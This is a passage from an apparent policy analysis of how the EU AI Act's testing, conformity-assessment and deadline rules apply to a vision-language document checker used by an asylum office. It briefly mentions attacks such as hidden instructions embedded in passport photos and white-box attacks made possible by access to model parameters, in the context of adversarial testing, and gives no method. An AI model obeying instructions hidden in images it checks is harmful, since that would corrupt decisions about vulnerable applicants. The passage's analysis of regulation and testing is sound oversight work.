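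Article 9 requires providers to test their systems before sale, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. This is stricter than the US memorandum M-25-21, which lets an agency see the results before it decides what counts as good enough. But the provider still chooses the thresholds, and the Act doesn't set a minimum number of tests.

Article 15 also requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, but that figure can mislead. Suppose that 3% of 10,000 documents are forged, and that the checker catches 90% of the forgeries but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine documents. The checker would be right about 94.9% of the time, while a model that never flagged anything would be right 97% of the time. Nearly two thirds of the checker's flags would fall on honest applicants' documents, a problem it shares with judge models looking for rare harms. The office therefore needs both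 error rates and the miss rate on attacked documents.

A provider can sometimes meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products in general. The office should ask whether the provider's declaration under that law deals with hostile images or only with ordinary software security.

### What Article 27 asks of the office

Before first using the checker, the office must assess its effects on fundamental rights. It has to describe how and how often it will use the system, who could be affected, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong. For example, the office might note that handwritten certificates from some countries are rare in training data, so the model may flag them too often. The office then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the regulator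 for products already on sale or in use.

Article 27 doesn't require the office to test anything. The office can rely on the provider's information and, in similar cases, on earlier assessments. M-25-21, by contrast, requires the agency itself to test. The EU rule suits a small office that can't run its own tests, but it also lets the office describe the risk of false flags without measuring it on its own documents.

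The 2026 amendment lets the office refer to its existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it, and requires the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, to prepare a template. This should save work, though a template won't show which certificates the model misreads. Also unlike the US rule, Article 26 requires the office to tell applicants that a high-risk system helps with decisions about them.

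### Who checks the system

Article 43 sets out who checks a high-risk system before use. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to make such checks.

| System | Who checks |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems outside biometrics, including the document checker | The provider |
| Biometric system that fully follows recognised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
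| Biometric system where standards are missing or only partly followed | A notified body |
| Biometric system that needs or gets an outside check, for police, immigration or asylum authorities | The market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |

The document checker therefore gets no outside assessment, even though an asylum authority uses it. The special rule for these authorities applies only to biometric systems, such as cameras that search a reception centre for faces on a watch list. For those systems, the market surveillance authority carries out any outside assessment, and it must be a data protection regulator or a similarly independent body. That independence is a good safeguard, but the regulator might later have to investigate a system it approved.

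When providers check their own systems, they compare their quality controls and technical file with the Act's requirements and sign a declaration. The file must include dated and signed test reports. When a notified body does the check, it can examine the test data, demand further tests, and run its own if the provider's are not good enough. As a last resort, it can get access to the trained model and its parameters, which would allow white-box attacks.

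Notified bodies also need skills that match the systems they assess. The European Parliament and Council created separate codes for AI that processes images and for generative AI, so approval to assess ordinary image classifiers doesn't by itself cover a VLM. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and a biometric system based on it, the AI Office is usually responsible for any outside check and delegates it to a notified body. The company still pays that body directly, but the Commission can take the work away if the body does it badly.

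### Arguments over self-assessment

The Act's stated reason for self-assessment is that professional certifiers have mostly worked on product safety, so outside checks should start on a small scale. This reasoning has some merit, since a certifier used to lifts and toys may add cost without finding a hidden instruction in a passport photo. Providers also know their systems best, and those that make false declarations risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching their duties.

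A provider that sets its own threshold and grades its own test has a reason to be lenient. Even an honest provider won't test for an attack it hasn't thought of. The European Commission describes people in migration cases as often particularly vulnerable and dependent on the authorities' decisions. If the model flags an applicant's genuine certificate, the applicant may never learn why the officer doubted it, so errors could go unnoticed for years.

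The threat of fines is weaker when an asylum office is itself the provider, because each country decides how far it will fine public bodies. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the regulator to organise technical tests if the documents don't show whether someone's rights were infringed. This power is useful only once somebody suspects a problem.

Self-assessment is easier to justify for routine accuracy, where a good standard could specify the test, than for attacks that depend on the tester's imagination. The Commission can extend outside checks to the rest of Annex III after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Until it does, an asylum office that wants an independent test has to require one in the contract.

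### Adversarial testing of general-purpose models

Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, to find and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms across the EU market. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. These duties have applied since August 2025. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that they became enforceable on 2 August 2026, so the delay to the high-risk rules doesn't affect them.

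Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. They can also skip it if they search early and find nobody suitable, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

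The code's signatories also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release and not to retaliate against those who follow rules on responsible disclosure. This could protect some researchers from losing access because of their tests, as one laboratory did with OpenAI. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers the code's requirement that providers assign responsibility within the company for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks.

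Article 55 tests don't replace tests of the asylum office's document checker. The code concentrates on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so a developer could test thoroughly for all of these risks without testing the model on a doctored birth certificate. The company that builds the checker on top of the model still has to meet Article 15.

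### Missing standards and the 2026 delay

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing European standards, at the Commission's request, that are supposed to turn phrases like "appropriate level" into methods a tester can follow. Smuha explains in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that if a provider follows an official harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. So the standards will largely determine how much testing is enough, including how hard a provider must attack its own system.

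The technical standards were still late in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council gave this as a main reason for delaying the Act's rules. They also cited late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, and argued that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. For biometric systems, the lack of standards makes an outside check compulsory, so better standards will let more providers check themselves.

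The Official Journal of 24 July 2026 sets out the new dates, some of which the amendment left unchanged from the original Act.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements and duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The same for AI in products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
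| 31 December 2030 | Final date for older parts of the EU's large border and migration databases |

Article 43 is not postponed, but it has little effect until the requirements checked under it come into force. The last date in the table comes from eu-LISA (2024), the agency that runs the databases, and covers parts in use before 2 August 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes the Act as taking full effect in 2028, but it will take longer for many public systems.

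The Act gives older systems a grace period, which depends on when a provider first sold that type and model. If a company sells one document checker in November 2027, an asylum office could buy an identical one in 2029, and neither checker would have to comply until August 2030. A significant change to the design would end the grace period early. A company that replaces the underlying vision-language model every few months may therefore lose the grace period quickly, or may delay a safer version to keep it.

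A new rule on images took effect sooner, on 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies if that is the system's purpose, or if it is a foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council note that legitimate red-teaming for child sexual abuse material can continue where national law provides a defence. Testers in Europe should therefore get legal advice before assuming that such a test is banned or allowed.

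The delay has critics on opposite sides. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly buy time. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the public policy scholar Philip Haynes places the delay in a wider political argument over innovation, competitiveness and public protection. Critics concerned with public protection object that asylum offices can keep using document checkers for 16 more months without the Act's high-risk safeguards, although data protection law still applies.

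A short delay is reasonable if it produces usable standards, because a provider that has to guess what "appropriate" means may produce a lot of documentation but run few useful tests. But the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, providers will have to choose their own tests in December 2027, and regulators will have no agreed measure for judging them.
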